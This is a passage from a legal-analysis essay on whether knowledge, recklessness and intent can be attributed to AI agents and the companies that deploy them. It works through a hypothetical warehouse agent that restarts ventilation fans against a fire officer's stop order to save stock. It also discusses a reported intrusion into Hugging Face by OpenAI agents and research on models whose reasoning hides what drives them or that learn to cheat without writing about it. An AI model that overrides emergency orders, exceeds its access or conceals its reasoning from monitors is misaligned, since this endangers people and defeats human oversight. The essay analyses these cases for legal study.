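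*Global-Tech* was a civil case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) describes it as the first Supreme Court holding that wilful blindness can stand in for actual knowledge, with potential effects on every federal crime that requires knowledge. Justice Kennedy dissented partly because of those effects on criminal law, since the Court had not heard from criminal defence lawyers on the point. He wrote that "willful blindness is not knowledge", doubted that the two are always equally blameworthy, and thought a person's reasons for staying ignorant might matter. That seems right about the manager. She would be less to blame if she skipped the drills because they needed firefighters who were busy with real calls than if she skipped them so that she could deny everything later.

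The last of the three, the executive whom nobody told, did not know about the failed drills and did not consciously disregard them, so he was not reckless under either the Code or *R v G*. He may have been negligent, since a reasonable person in charge of selling software that runs ventilation in chemical warehouses would ask how it behaves in a fire. To convict him of a crime based on negligence, a prosecutor would have to show that not asking was a gross failure. If he had told his staff to leave failed tests out of their reports to him, he would be in much the same position as Pentalpha.

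### From one fire to a thousand emergencies

So far the question has been what people knew about one fire. A developer that sells the agent widely can predict a good deal more than that. Suppose that every site has five emergencies a year in which someone gives a stop instruction, and that the agent interferes with 3 per cent of instructions, each time independently of the others. The chance of at least one interference at a given site in a year is

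1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14, or 14 per cent.

With 200 sites there are 1,000 emergencies a year, so the developer should expect about 30 interferences. The chance of a year without any is 0.97¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 6 in 100 trillion. Unlike a customer with one warehouse, the developer can't reasonably hope to avoid the problem this year.

The calculation holds up against ordinary sampling error. Twelve failures in 400 drills are compatible with a true failure rate between about 1.7 and 5.2 per cent, and even at 1.7 per cent the chance of a year without a failure across 200 sites is below one in ten million. The calculation is more vulnerable to the drills being unrepresentative. If all 12 failures came from one odd floor plan that no customer has, the real rate could be close to zero.

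Not every interference causes an injury. If one interference in 50 hurts somebody, the chance of at least one injury across all 200 sites is about 45 per cent in one year and 99.8 per cent over ten years. An injury is therefore practically certain over ten years but far from certain over one, and the Code's definition doesn't specify which period a court should use. It does require actual awareness, so a prosecutor would need evidence that someone at the company had done this calculation or understood roughly what the result would be.

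Someone who can predict statistically that people will be hurt might count as knowing it, or only as reckless. The law professor Kenneth Simons discusses this general problem in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). The owner of a construction company may be able to predict from reliable data that a large project will kill some workers. Courts don't treat him like someone who knows that a single act will kill the person in front of him, and they may not find him at fault at all if he has taken proper precautions. Simons broadly defends this difference, because concentrating a grave danger on one or a few people is harder to justify than spreading small risks over many, and because a long series of acceptable acts doesn't become wrong merely because someone has added up the risks.

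In its commentary on intentional harm, the Restatement (Third) of Torts would similarly limit knowledge of a substantially certain result to cases where the harm will fall on a particular victim, or on someone in a small class of people within a localised area. The developer with 200 sites across a country would not meet this test, but a logistics company that kept using the agent in one building after it had trapped people there several times might.

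The main reason for such a limit is that without it every large manufacturer would be a knowing wrongdoer. Carmakers know that people will die in their cars, and ladder makers know that people will fall off their ladders. Two companies with the same product would also be treated differently solely because one sold more copies. A start-up that sold one copy of the faulty agent would be reckless, while a competitor that sold 200 would be knowing, even though each customer faced the same risk.

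One reply is that these manufacturers do knowingly cause harm but are usually justified in doing so. That may be right morally, but it fits the Code badly. Recklessness requires an "unjustifiable" risk, so the benefits of cars are relevant from the start. The definition of knowledge has no such requirement, so a carmaker would have to admit knowing that it kills people and then look for a separate defence.

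The carmaker knows only that driving is dangerous, while the AI developer knows about a specific fault that it could repair. This is probably the difference that most people would care about. It makes a finding of recklessness more likely, because it bears on whether the risk was justified. It does not establish knowledge, which depends on how certain the harm was.

The word "conduct" is a bigger problem for the developer's defense. The Code requires that the defendant was practically certain that *his conduct* would cause the result. A ladder maker's conduct consists of thousands of sales over many years, and it seems artificial to treat them as one act. A software company can send an update to all 200 warehouses with a single decision. If that update contains the fault, the prosecutor still has to add up the later emergencies to reach near certainty, but doesn't have to combine separate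 acts by the company.

Even so, under current US law a developer who had done the sum would most likely be reckless about injury, not knowing. Simons's argument and the Restatement both support this view, and the result of the sum depends on the period it covers. The developer does know the circumstance that its agent overrides fire officers. A legislature that wants to punish knowing conduct could base the offence on that circumstance, for example by prohibiting the sale of an agent that the seller knows will defeat responders' orders. The prosecutor would then not need to prove that anyone foresaw a particular death.

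### How well jurors draw the line

All of this assumes that jurors can tell knowledge from recklessness. Shen, Hoffman and colleagues tested this assumption in *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), using thirty short stories about a man called John. Each story had five versions that differed only in John's state of mind: purposeful, knowing, reckless, negligent or blameless. In one story, he throws a small rock over a fence and it hits his neighbour's window. In the reckless version, he is aware of a substantial risk of hitting the window and chooses to ignore it.

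Each participant read thirty scenarios, one from each story. In some experiments the task was to rate how much punishment John deserved, from 0 to 9. In another it was to pick the legal definition that matched his state of mind, with all the definitions in view. Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *The Language of Mens Rea*, report how often participants chose correctly:

| John's state of mind | Correct answers |
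|---|---|
| Blameless | 88% |
| Purposeful | 78% |
| Knowing | 50% |
| Negligent | 48% |
| Reckless | 40% |

The participants did better than random guessing, which would have produced 20 per cent, but they misclassified recklessness more often than they recognised it. The punishment ratings showed a similar pattern. People punished purposeful harm most and negligent harm less than knowing or reckless harm, but they often punished knowing harm no more than reckless harm, and sometimes less.

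Participants may have punished knowing and reckless harm similarly because they couldn't tell them apart, or because they didn't think the difference mattered. The 2014 experiments, with more than 1,600 new participants, were designed to separate these explanations by improving the wording. For example, the new definition of recklessness omitted "consciously disregards", because a person who acts knowingly also disregards a risk, and an even larger one. The new wording helped people identify recklessness but did not change how they punished it, and knowing and reckless remained by far the hardest categories to identify. In the original study, too, participants who sorted more than 75 per cent of the scenarios correctly did not punish knowing harm significantly more than reckless harm. This suggests that confusion is only part of the explanation, and that many people see little moral difference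 between the two.

Other researchers reached different results. Severance, Goodman and Loftus (1992) found that 46 students could reliably distinguish only intention from negligence, and that jury instructions didn't help. Robinson and Darley (1995) found that people assigned more liability to knowing than to reckless conduct. Shen and colleagues think design flaws may explain some of the conflict, because participants in both earlier studies saw all versions of a story together, which made the differences obvious.

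The findings may also differ because people care a good deal about whether someone knew a fact, and much less about whether he thought harm was certain or merely likely. Robinson and Darley's property scenarios were about a circumstance, namely whether the defendant realised that the property he damaged was not his own, while Shen's team tested only results. This is only a guess, because no experiment described here compares the two directly.

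The closest experiment to the warehouse case is by Mueller, Solan and Darley (2012), as summarised by Ginther and colleagues. Participants read about a workman who was electrocuted while attempting an emergency repair, and the researchers varied how likely the employer thought such an injury was. Even when the employer put the likelihood at 3 per cent, the same figure as in the drills, 35 per cent of participants who read the reckless version concluded that the employer had acted *intentionally*. Whether the employer knew who would be hurt made no difference, at least within a limited group, but it mattered whether the employer knew when the injury would happen, and knowing how it would happen was essential. A developer who has read the drill results knows how someone might be hurt but not who or when. Jurors might therefore judge the developer more harshly than a court applying the Restatement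 would.

Real trials differ from these experiments in ways that could raise or lower the error rate. Jurors discuss the case, which may correct some mistakes. But they must infer what the defendant was thinking from emails and testimony, whereas the scenarios stated it. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018) examined how people make such inferences, both about knowledge of results and about knowledge of facts, such as whether a briefcase contains drugs. Its abstract notes how little research there had been on this. Jurors also usually answer yes or no rather than choosing among five definitions. *Contrasting Guilty Minds* investigates whether lay people understand "knowingly" differently depending on which other terms they have in mind. If they do, including a lesser charge of recklessness could affect whether a jury convicts on the knowing charge.

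Where the procedure allows it, a judge can reduce the problem by asking the jury narrower questions. Jurors can answer "Did the manager read the warning?" and "Did she cancel the drill so that she would not find out?" more easily than "Was she knowing or reckless?"

Brain scans offer some evidence that knowledge and recklessness are different mental states. Vilares and colleagues (2017) scanned forty volunteers while they decided whether to carry a suitcase that they knew contained contraband or knew only might contain it. A machine-learning program could often tell from the scans which situation a volunteer was in. Jones, Montague and Yaffe, who took part in the research, describe it in *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (2020) as the first attempt to detect differences between mental states relevant to criminal law. They also report that the order in which people received the information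 mattered. The experiment gives a jury no practical help, because it tested awareness of a circumstance rather than a result, and a later scan cannot show what a manager was thinking when she cancelled the drills. Nor does a difference in the brain show that one state deserves more punishment than the other.

### Whether knowing interference deserves a heavier penalty

Shen and colleagues illustrate the case for a heavier penalty with a hunter who wants to kill a bird. A hunter who shoots over a person's head and hits him by mistake perhaps deserves a lighter penalty than one who shoots through him to reach the bird. The first can hope that nobody will be hurt, while the second accepts the person's death in order to get the bird. A manager who restarts the fans knowing that the smoke will kill a trapped worker makes a choice similar to the second hunter's. She also had the clearest chance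 to stop, so the threat of punishment should have had the most effect on her.

One argument against treating knowing interference as worse than reckless interference is that there is no clear line between a very high risk and practical certainty. It is difficult to see why a person who is 95 per cent sure that the smoke will kill should be in a lower category than one who is 99 per cent sure. The person's reasons may also matter more than either probability. Someone might restart the fans knowing that one worker will die, because leaving them off would suffocate ten others. That seems far less wicked than running a 10 per cent risk of killing the worker to save some stock.

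Ginther and colleagues point out that the Code makes little use of the distinction for results. Its definition of murder, for example, includes reckless killings that show extreme indifference to human life. The crime of causing a catastrophe is an exception. It covers fires and releases of poison gas, so it could apply to a warehouse full of solvents. It is a second-degree felony if the defendant acted knowingly and a third-degree felony if he was reckless. Ginther and colleagues think extreme recklessness probably belongs in the higher grade there too.

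A heavier penalty for knowledge may also discourage testing, since a company gains more by not finding out about problems as the extra penalty grows. The developer that runs 400 drills creates a record of what its staff knew, while a competitor that runs none can be accused only of negligence unless someone there already suspected a problem. The doctrine of wilful blindness reduces this difference, but it does not cover the manager who never thought about fires at all.

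Shen and colleagues considered several reforms, from clearer jury instructions to abandoning the knowing/reckless distinction, either altogether or only for homicide. For interference in emergencies, there is a good case for keeping the distinction for circumstances, such as the source of an order, and dropping it for injuries. Someone who defeats an order knowing that it comes from the fire officer has defied a rescuer, which is worse than taking a chance on whether the order was genuine. If a worker then dies, the maximum sentence for the death could be the same whether the defendant thought death was certain or only a serious risk, and the judge could consider the difference when sentencing within that maximum.

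## Whether software can know or disregard a risk

In version 3 of the warehouse example, the log records that the fire officer's order was genuine and that the fans were restarted to protect the stock. If a night watchman had written those entries, they would almost prove that he knew he was defying the fire officer's order. Saying that the agent "knew" this could mean that it had a mental state, that it behaved as if it had one, or that the law should treat it as if it had one.

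None of these claims implies the others. A nine-year-old who sets fire to a shed may know what fire does, but English courts cannot convict a child under ten. A company has no brain, yet courts convict companies of crimes that require knowledge.

Whether the agent had a mental state such as knowledge depends on how knowledge is defined. The Model Penal Code defines it as awareness, and if awareness requires conscious experience, no expert witness can currently tell a court whether the agent had any. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) describes the view of Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that many such systems cannot mean anything by their output, because they only mimic their training data. Functionalist philosophers instead think that a system knows a fact if it takes in the information and uses it to guide its actions. On that view,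 an engineer could investigate whether the agent knew the officer's identity by finding out whether that information affected its decision.

The claim about behaviour is easier to defend, because prosecutors cannot look inside a human mind either and often rely on circumstantial evidence, as the legal site Just Security explains. But jurors who infer a watchman's knowledge from his conduct already accept that he has a mind, whereas it is disputed whether software has one. *Law-Following AI* (2025) describes the danger from AI agents in terms of conduct that would be illegal if a human did it. That comparison does not help much if the offence is *knowing* obstruction, because someone still has to decide what the imagined human knew.

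### Objective standards and imputed intent

Most legal scholars focus on how the law should treat the agent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the premise that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do. If liability depends on intention, companies could escape it by handing a task to software. Ayres and Balkin would therefore use objective standards, such as whether the conduct was reasonable. They do not propose to hold the software responsible, since, as they write elsewhere, AI programs "are not the responsible actors".

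An objective standard works well for the family's negligence claim. They would ask whether a reasonable company would have installed a system that could restart fans after a firefighter had stopped them, and the log entries would hardly matter. But it cannot be used to prove an offence that requires knowledge, and it gives no reason to treat version 3 as more serious than version 1, where a network link broke.

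Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, think that Ayres and Balkin underestimate how far the law has already moved away from asking what anyone had in mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 contract case from Virginia, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said that he had been joking. The judges held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably appeared serious. On this account, intent is a tool for deciding who bears the consequences of an act, so a court can treat software's conduct as intentional for one legal purpose and not for another. Gervais and Nay propose five factors:

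- how much the system acts on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how far its behaviour resists explanation
- how dangerous or sensitive the setting is

In version 3, the agent restarted the fans without a human instruction, pursued its goal after someone had blocked it, and did so in a building full of solvents, which would satisfy at least three factors. The danger of the setting justifies demanding more care from the companies, but it isn't evidence that the restart was purposeful. Opacity is an even stranger factor, because behaviour would count as more "intentional" the less anyone could explain it. It is a better reason to make the developer prove what happened.

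Gervais and Nay support the factor on persistence with an experiment. In fifty trials, they gave an AI agent the task of building a small web server and sabotaged its work with missing software, permission errors and corrupted files. The agent changed its methods but never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. This is weak evidence about interference, because none of the obstacles was a person with the authority to stop the work. Another limitation is that an AI coding tool, Claude Code, designed, ran and initially evaluated the experiments with little human steering.

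The two pairs of scholars are closer than *The Phantom Agent* suggests, since both want people and companies to pay. Gervais and Nay would attribute the agent's conduct to its principal, as the law does with an employee's, and they believe existing doctrines already allow this. That seems too optimistic, since English vicarious liability does not extend to AI tools. For the United States, Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* quotes the established view in agency law that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", because a program cannot have rights or obligations. On that view, people who use a program are liable only for their own wrongdoing, as they would be with any other tool.

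In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) avoid this difficulty by treating the system's features as evidence about people. They use its goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the care its makers took. In version 3, a court would look for a training reward for saving stock, check whether the agent's forecasts showed smoke moving towards the worker, and ask why nothing prevented a restart after a manual stop.

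The proxy for care is the most convincing, because engineers decide whether to build such a lock. The proxy for intent has a gap in cases of interference. Mukherjee and Chang describe a system's goals as the "encoded, operational will of its human creators", but training can produce goals that nobody chose. The proxy for foresight has a timing problem, because when the developer sold the agent, it could not have read a forecast the agent made later, during the fire. The forecast would show that the agent could make such forecasts, but this helps the family only if the developer could have discovered that ability by testing.

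### Punishing the agent itself

The Israeli criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy went further in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). He argued that a crime requires only an act and the mental element in its definition, and that neither has to be human. He took knowledge to mean receiving factual data through the senses and understanding it, and thought a machine with sensors and a processor could do both. The agent in version 3 received the order and classified it correctly, so on Hallevy's account it knew about the order. He also thought that courts could adapt punishments, for example by deleting a system instead of executing it, or taking it out of use for a period instead of imprisoning it.

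Critics can dispute either the premise about knowledge or the one about punishment. If classifying an input correctly is enough for understanding, even a smoke detector comes close to knowing that there is a fire. Deleting the warehouse agent would achieve little if identical copies ran in 199 other warehouses. Deleting every copy would punish the developer and its customers, even though the court had not asked whether either was at fault.

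Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch considered the idea more sympathetically in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They thought it was coherent, since the law already punishes companies and could define intention by what a system does. Convicting an AI system might also express condemnation on behalf of victims, and owners might be more careful if they could lose a valuable system. But they rejected the idea because it would require some form of legal personality for AI, and because civil liability and modest new duties for people could provide most of the benefits with fewer drawbacks. This seems the better argument, since it doesn't depend on proving that software can never have a mind.

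Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, also finds punishing the AI unsatisfying in practice, although he worries that otherwise nobody will be held responsible for some harms. Making the AI a legal person wouldn't necessarily fill that gap. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, punish and replace. The warehouse agent has no such officeholder unless the law appoints one. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, has suggested treating algorithms as part of the mind of the company that uses them, which would at least provide a defendant that can pay.

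### A formal definition of blame and intention

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner defined these concepts without addressing consciousness. Their definitions apply to anything that can be described by its possible actions, the probabilities it assigns to their results, and the value it places on those results.

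Blameworthiness depends on how much an action raised the probability of the harm, and on how costly it would have been to do something else. For an action *a*, an alternative *b* and a harm *H*, the definition is:

blame = max(0, P(H if a) − P(H if b)) × [N − max(0, c(b) − c(a))] / N

Here *c* is the expected cost of each action, and *N* is a number larger than any of these costs. The larger *N* is, the less cost counts as an excuse. If there are several alternatives, the agent's blameworthiness is the highest value calculated for any of them.

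Suppose that the agent in version 3 put the worker's chance of dying at 60 per cent with the fans on and 20 per cent with them off. The fans kept the chemicals cool, so the agent gave the £500,000 of stock a 90 per cent chance of surviving with them on and 30 per cent with them off. Leaving the fans off would have cost an extra £300,000 on average. If N is £10 million, the agent's blameworthiness for the death is 0.4 × 0.97, or about 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. If N is only £600,000, the figure falls to 0.2. The formula does not determine which N a court should use. Choosing N is a moral judgement about stock and lives, much like a jury's decision on whether a risk was unjustifiable.

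The definition of intention uses a thought experiment. An agent that does *a* intends to affect something if, were that thing guaranteed to turn out as it would after *a*, the agent would have no reason to prefer *a*. More exactly, the agent intends to affect a set of variables *O* if some set *S* that includes *O* meets two conditions:

1. If every variable in S took the value that it would have taken after *a*, in each situation the agent considers possible, some alternative would have an expected value at least as high as that of *a*.
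2. No smaller set within S meets the first condition.

The agent intends a particular result, such as the stock's survival, if it also thinks the result could follow from *a* and prefers it to the other possible results.

For example, suppose the agent scores 100 points for saving the stock and loses 50 if the worker dies. Restarting the fans is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 60 points. The table gives the value of leaving them off under different guarantees.

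| What is guaranteed to turn out as it would after a restart | Value of leaving the fans off | Does it remove the reason to restart? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 − 10 = 20 | No |
| The stock's fate | 90 − 10 = 80 | Yes |
| The worker's fate | 30 − 30 = 0 | No |

The agent therefore intended to save the stock but not to cause the death. If it were human, it would probably be found to have known the source of the order but to have been reckless about the death, because 60 per cent is far from the practical certainty that knowledge requires.

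A small change in the facts makes the delay to the rescue intentional. Suppose the fans protected the stock only by keeping the fire crew out, because water from the hoses would have ruined it. If the crew were going to be delayed anyway, leaving the fans off would be worth 90 − 30 = 60 points, the same as restarting them. The agent would then have no reason to restart them, so on this definition it intended the delay as a means of saving the stock. This is close to the conduct covered by section 326 of the Restatement (Second), on intentionally preventing a rescue. The Restatement defines intention more broadly, to include results that a person believes are substantially certain, even if they are only side effects.

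These numbers are hard to infer from a single act, because the agent may have had the wrong values or the wrong facts. An agent with these probabilities would have restarted the fans only if it gave the worker's death a weight of 150 points or less, which seems shockingly indifferent. But an agent that believed the building was empty would have restarted them whatever weight it gave to human life. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a related definition to infer the intentions of language models from their behaviour, which requires observing more than one choice.

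### What the log can prove

Some log entries are ordinary machine records, such as the time a message arrived or a command went to the fans. A court can use these to tell version 1, where the order never reached the agent, from version 3. But a language model generated the entry about protecting the stock. In many current systems, a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and engineers call this text a chain of thought. A court would need to decide whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the action.

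In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but the result is a reason not to treat the lack of an incriminating entry as proof of innocence.

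There is more reason to trust a model's logged reasoning when the task is harder. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that when models had to work through a complicated clue to use it, their reasoning almost always showed that they were using it. A model may not need to reason at all to recognise a fire officer's order, but it probably would to plan a way round a locked switch. The log would therefore be more reliable evidence of an elaborate evasion than of a simple restart.

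Developers can also damage this evidence unintentionally. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Lawyers should therefore ask how the developer trained the agent's reasoning before relying on a clean log.

The agent's explanations after the fire deserve the least weight. EPIC, a US privacy advocacy group, describes a mother who asked ChatGPT to report what had gone wrong in its conversations with her son. It produced what looked like a confession, but EPIC argues that the chatbot was only generating text that resembled an analysis of errors. Although EPIC's argument isn't based on measurement, it is a good reason for an investigator not to rely only on the agent's own account of why it restarted the fans.

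The two entries in version 3 still have some value as evidence. If the agent wrote the first entry before it sent the restart command, and the entry was still part of the text that the model was processing, the information about the officer was available to it. Experts could test whether it used that information by replaying the fire in a simulator. They could run the same agent 100 times with a genuine order and 100 times with an order from an unknown caller, then repeat both sets of runs with no stock in the building. If it restarted the fans 90 times with stock and 5 times without, the entry about protecting the stock would be believable. The developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model and its settings for these tests. The replays would show only how the agent tends to behave, not what happened on the night.

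### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2*

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge mattered when software made a contract. B2C2 used its own program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. On 19 April 2017, a fault cut the exchange off from outside market prices. The exchange started closing customers' positions automatically, and B2C2's program sold those customers ether at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

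Quoine argued that the customers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 must have known it. Nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew or believed when he wrote the program, and at anything he learned before the trades. He had set the price of 10 bitcoin as a fallback for when the program lacked market data. He had not expected it to lead to trades with people who were mistaken about the price, so B2C2 kept the benefit of its contracts. Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have let Quoine undo them.

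This approach suits version 2, in which the manager wrote a fixed list and the agent applied it. In version 3, a court using it would probably find no knowledge, because nobody wrote a rule to override fire officers. In version 4, the engineers' knowledge of the failed drills would count if they learned of them before the fire, even if that was after the sale. But the trial judge stressed that B2C2's program did only what its programmer had told it to do, and he expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that might be said to have a mind of its own. Lord Mance's question may be more useful for such systems, because it doesn't depend on finding a programmer who thought about the situation in advance.

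### Intent under the US anti-hacking law

American courts have come closest to the issue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law that applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity because Perplexity's shopping agent was logging into customers' Amazon accounts at the customers' request. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the decision as the first federal appeal ruling on agentic AI and the CFAA.

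According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer was therefore the person who accessed Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the technical arrangement mattered. The agent sent screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, which returned instructions, but Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. A more autonomous agent, or one that ran on its developer's servers, might lead to a different result.

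The ruling is of little help to a court deciding the warehouse case. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its agent did, and Wu notes that they did not reach the other elements of the CFAA claim, which include intent. The facts also differ, because Amazon's customers had asked the agent to shop, whereas nobody asked the warehouse agent to defy a fire officer. Wu would decide such cases by asking whose task the agent was carrying out. In the warehouse case, the answer might be the logistics company, because the agent was protecting its stock, but a company that gives an agent a task does not necessarily intend everything the agent does to complete it.

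The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a better comparison, because OpenAI says that nobody told them to do it. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. It suggests that prosecutors could charge a CFAA offence based on recklessness, since OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards while leaving a route to the internet.

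The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out the weakness in this theory, which is that even the reckless offence requires *intentional* access, and only the damage can be reckless. The post criticises the legal news site Above the Law for treating the models' apparent purpose as the necessary intent, because that would in effect make the models persons. This objection is persuasive under the current statute, and the Ninth Circuit's description of an agent as a tool supports it.

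Cohen and colleagues also rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991), which upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across computers and disabled many of them. The appeal judges held that prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage. *Morris* would help a prosecutor in a case against someone who released an agent intending it to break into other people's computers, but not in a case against a company whose staff believed they were running a contained test.

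### How lay people judge a reckless machine

Jurors may be much more willing than judges to believe that software can know things. Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer, in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), gave 513 people a story about an agent that knowingly ran a risk of serious harm. The agent was a human, a group such as a company, or an AI-controlled robot, and the harm either happened or did not. Participants rated all three agents fairly similarly on wrongness, blame and recklessness.

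Participants might have meant only that the robot "knew" in the way that a car's satnav "thinks" the driver is on another road. Stuart and Kneer therefore let some participants choose such a metaphorical description, but most declined. Participants were less willing to blame the robot when the harm occurred than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may worry about letting the responsible humans off once somebody has been hurt, but the experiment did not establish this.

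In a related experiment, reported in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart told 347 people about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser, and varied how sophisticated the system was. The more sophisticated it seemed, the more readily participants called it reckless, and the more blame they appeared to shift to it from its human user.

Participants read short stories and did not have to decide whether anyone would receive compensation. They also answered before AI agents were in common use, so attitudes may have changed. Still, a company in version 3 would have a good reason to describe its agent to the jury as a brilliant machine that made its own decision. The family's lawyers might be tempted to do the same, because it makes the restart sound worse, but they would risk directing the jury's anger at the agent, which cannot pay. A judge could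 limit the effect of such language by telling jurors that the agent is not a party and that they cannot assign it any responsibility.

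## What a company knows

If jurors cannot blame the agent, they will look to blame the companies. To convict a company of a crime that requires knowledge, a court has to attribute some person's knowledge to the company, and legal systems differ on whose knowledge counts.

The disagreement makes little difference to a simple negligence claim, because a developer is vicariously liable for an engineer who does his job carelessly. It matters for serious crimes and punitive damages. Suppose that in version 4 of the warehouse example a single engineer read about the 12 failed drills, realised that somebody could die, and approved the release to meet a sales deadline without telling anyone above him, and that a jury would call him reckless.

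### Whose mind counts

US federal courts use the broadest rule, *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"). A company is guilty if any employee, however junior, commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. Mukherjee and Chang trace the rule to *New York Central*, a 1909 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a railway company's conviction. A company can be guilty even if it forbade the conduct. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent had disobeyed his manager by joining a boycott of suppliers, and the appeal judges upheld the company's conviction.

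The engineer was doing his job and wanted his employer to make the sale, so this rule would attribute his recklessness to the developer. The rule is harsh on a company with one reckless employee and 10,000 careful ones. Such a company depends largely on prosecutors choosing not to charge it. The rule also usually wouldn't apply directly to a case like the warehouse fire, because a death in a private building is normally a matter for state law.

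Many states have adopted some version of section 2.07 of the Model Penal Code. Under the Code, a company is guilty of most serious offences only if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated the crime. The term covers officers and anyone else whose duties are so responsible that their conduct can fairly be taken to represent company policy. It probably includes a head of safety who decides which products ship, but not an engineer who runs tests. The developer would therefore escape conviction if the engineer kept the test results to himself, but not if an executive read them and recklessly approved the sale.

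The Code has a wider rule for offences that legislators create in other statutes and plainly intend to apply to companies. Under this rule, any employee's conduct is enough to make the company liable, unless it proves that the senior person responsible used due diligence to prevent the offence. A new crime of AI interference could fall under this rule.

English courts were traditionally stricter about whose mind counted. They required an offence by someone who represented the company's "directing mind and will", as the law firm HSF Kramer explains. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a shop ran out of washing powder at the advertised reduced price and charged a customer the full price, because the manager had not checked the shelves. Tesco had a defence if the fault lay with "another person" and Tesco itself had taken proper precautions. The House of Lords decided that the manager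 of one shop among hundreds counted as "another person". Only the directors, and anyone they had given full discretion, could act *as* Tesco.

This made large companies harder to convict than small ones, because their directors are further from the work. Since 26 December 2023, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act has made a company liable for economic crimes, such as fraud, that a senior manager commits. According to the law firm Reed Smith, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends this liability to every offence a senior manager commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of his authority. Another firm, Withers, notes that section 250 applies to offences committed on or after 29 June 2026.

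Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a senior manager as anyone who plays a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or in deciding how to manage them. A head of safety who is not a director could meet that description, but the engineer probably would not. The senior manager must also personally commit the offence. An executive who never heard about the drills would not have been reckless about them, and so would not make the developer guilty of a crime that requires recklessness.

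For the worker's death, an English prosecutor would more likely use the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which requires no guilty individual. A company commits corporate manslaughter if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of its duty of care. Senior management's part in the breach must be substantial. A developer whose senior managers let engineers approve their own failed tests could be convicted even if none of those managers knew about the fans.

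Australia's federal Criminal Code goes furthest in allowing evidence about the organisation itself. A prosecutor can prove a company's knowledge or recklessness through its board, a high managerial agent or its "corporate culture", meaning an attitude, policy, rule or practice in the company or the relevant part of it. The prosecutor can rely on culture by showing that it encouraged or tolerated breaches of the law, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. In version 4, the evidence might include bonuses tied to release dates, earlier failed tests that had never delayed a product, and the treatment of engineers who complained.

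Such evidence shows what would probably have happened to the engineer's warning if he had sent it. That is a fair ground for blame, but calling it knowledge uses the word too loosely, since a company can have a terrible culture and still not know about a particular fault. The Australian Law Reform Commission found in 2020 that courts had rarely considered these provisions. The provisions cover only some federal offences, so they would be unlikely to apply to a death in a warehouse.

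### Facts that nobody put together

Suppose instead that the engineer knew about the drills but thought the agent would be used in greenhouses. A sales manager knew the customers stored solvents but had not heard of the drills. A third employee knew that restarting fans during a fire could kill someone but had never worked on the agent. None of them was reckless, though between them they had all the facts.

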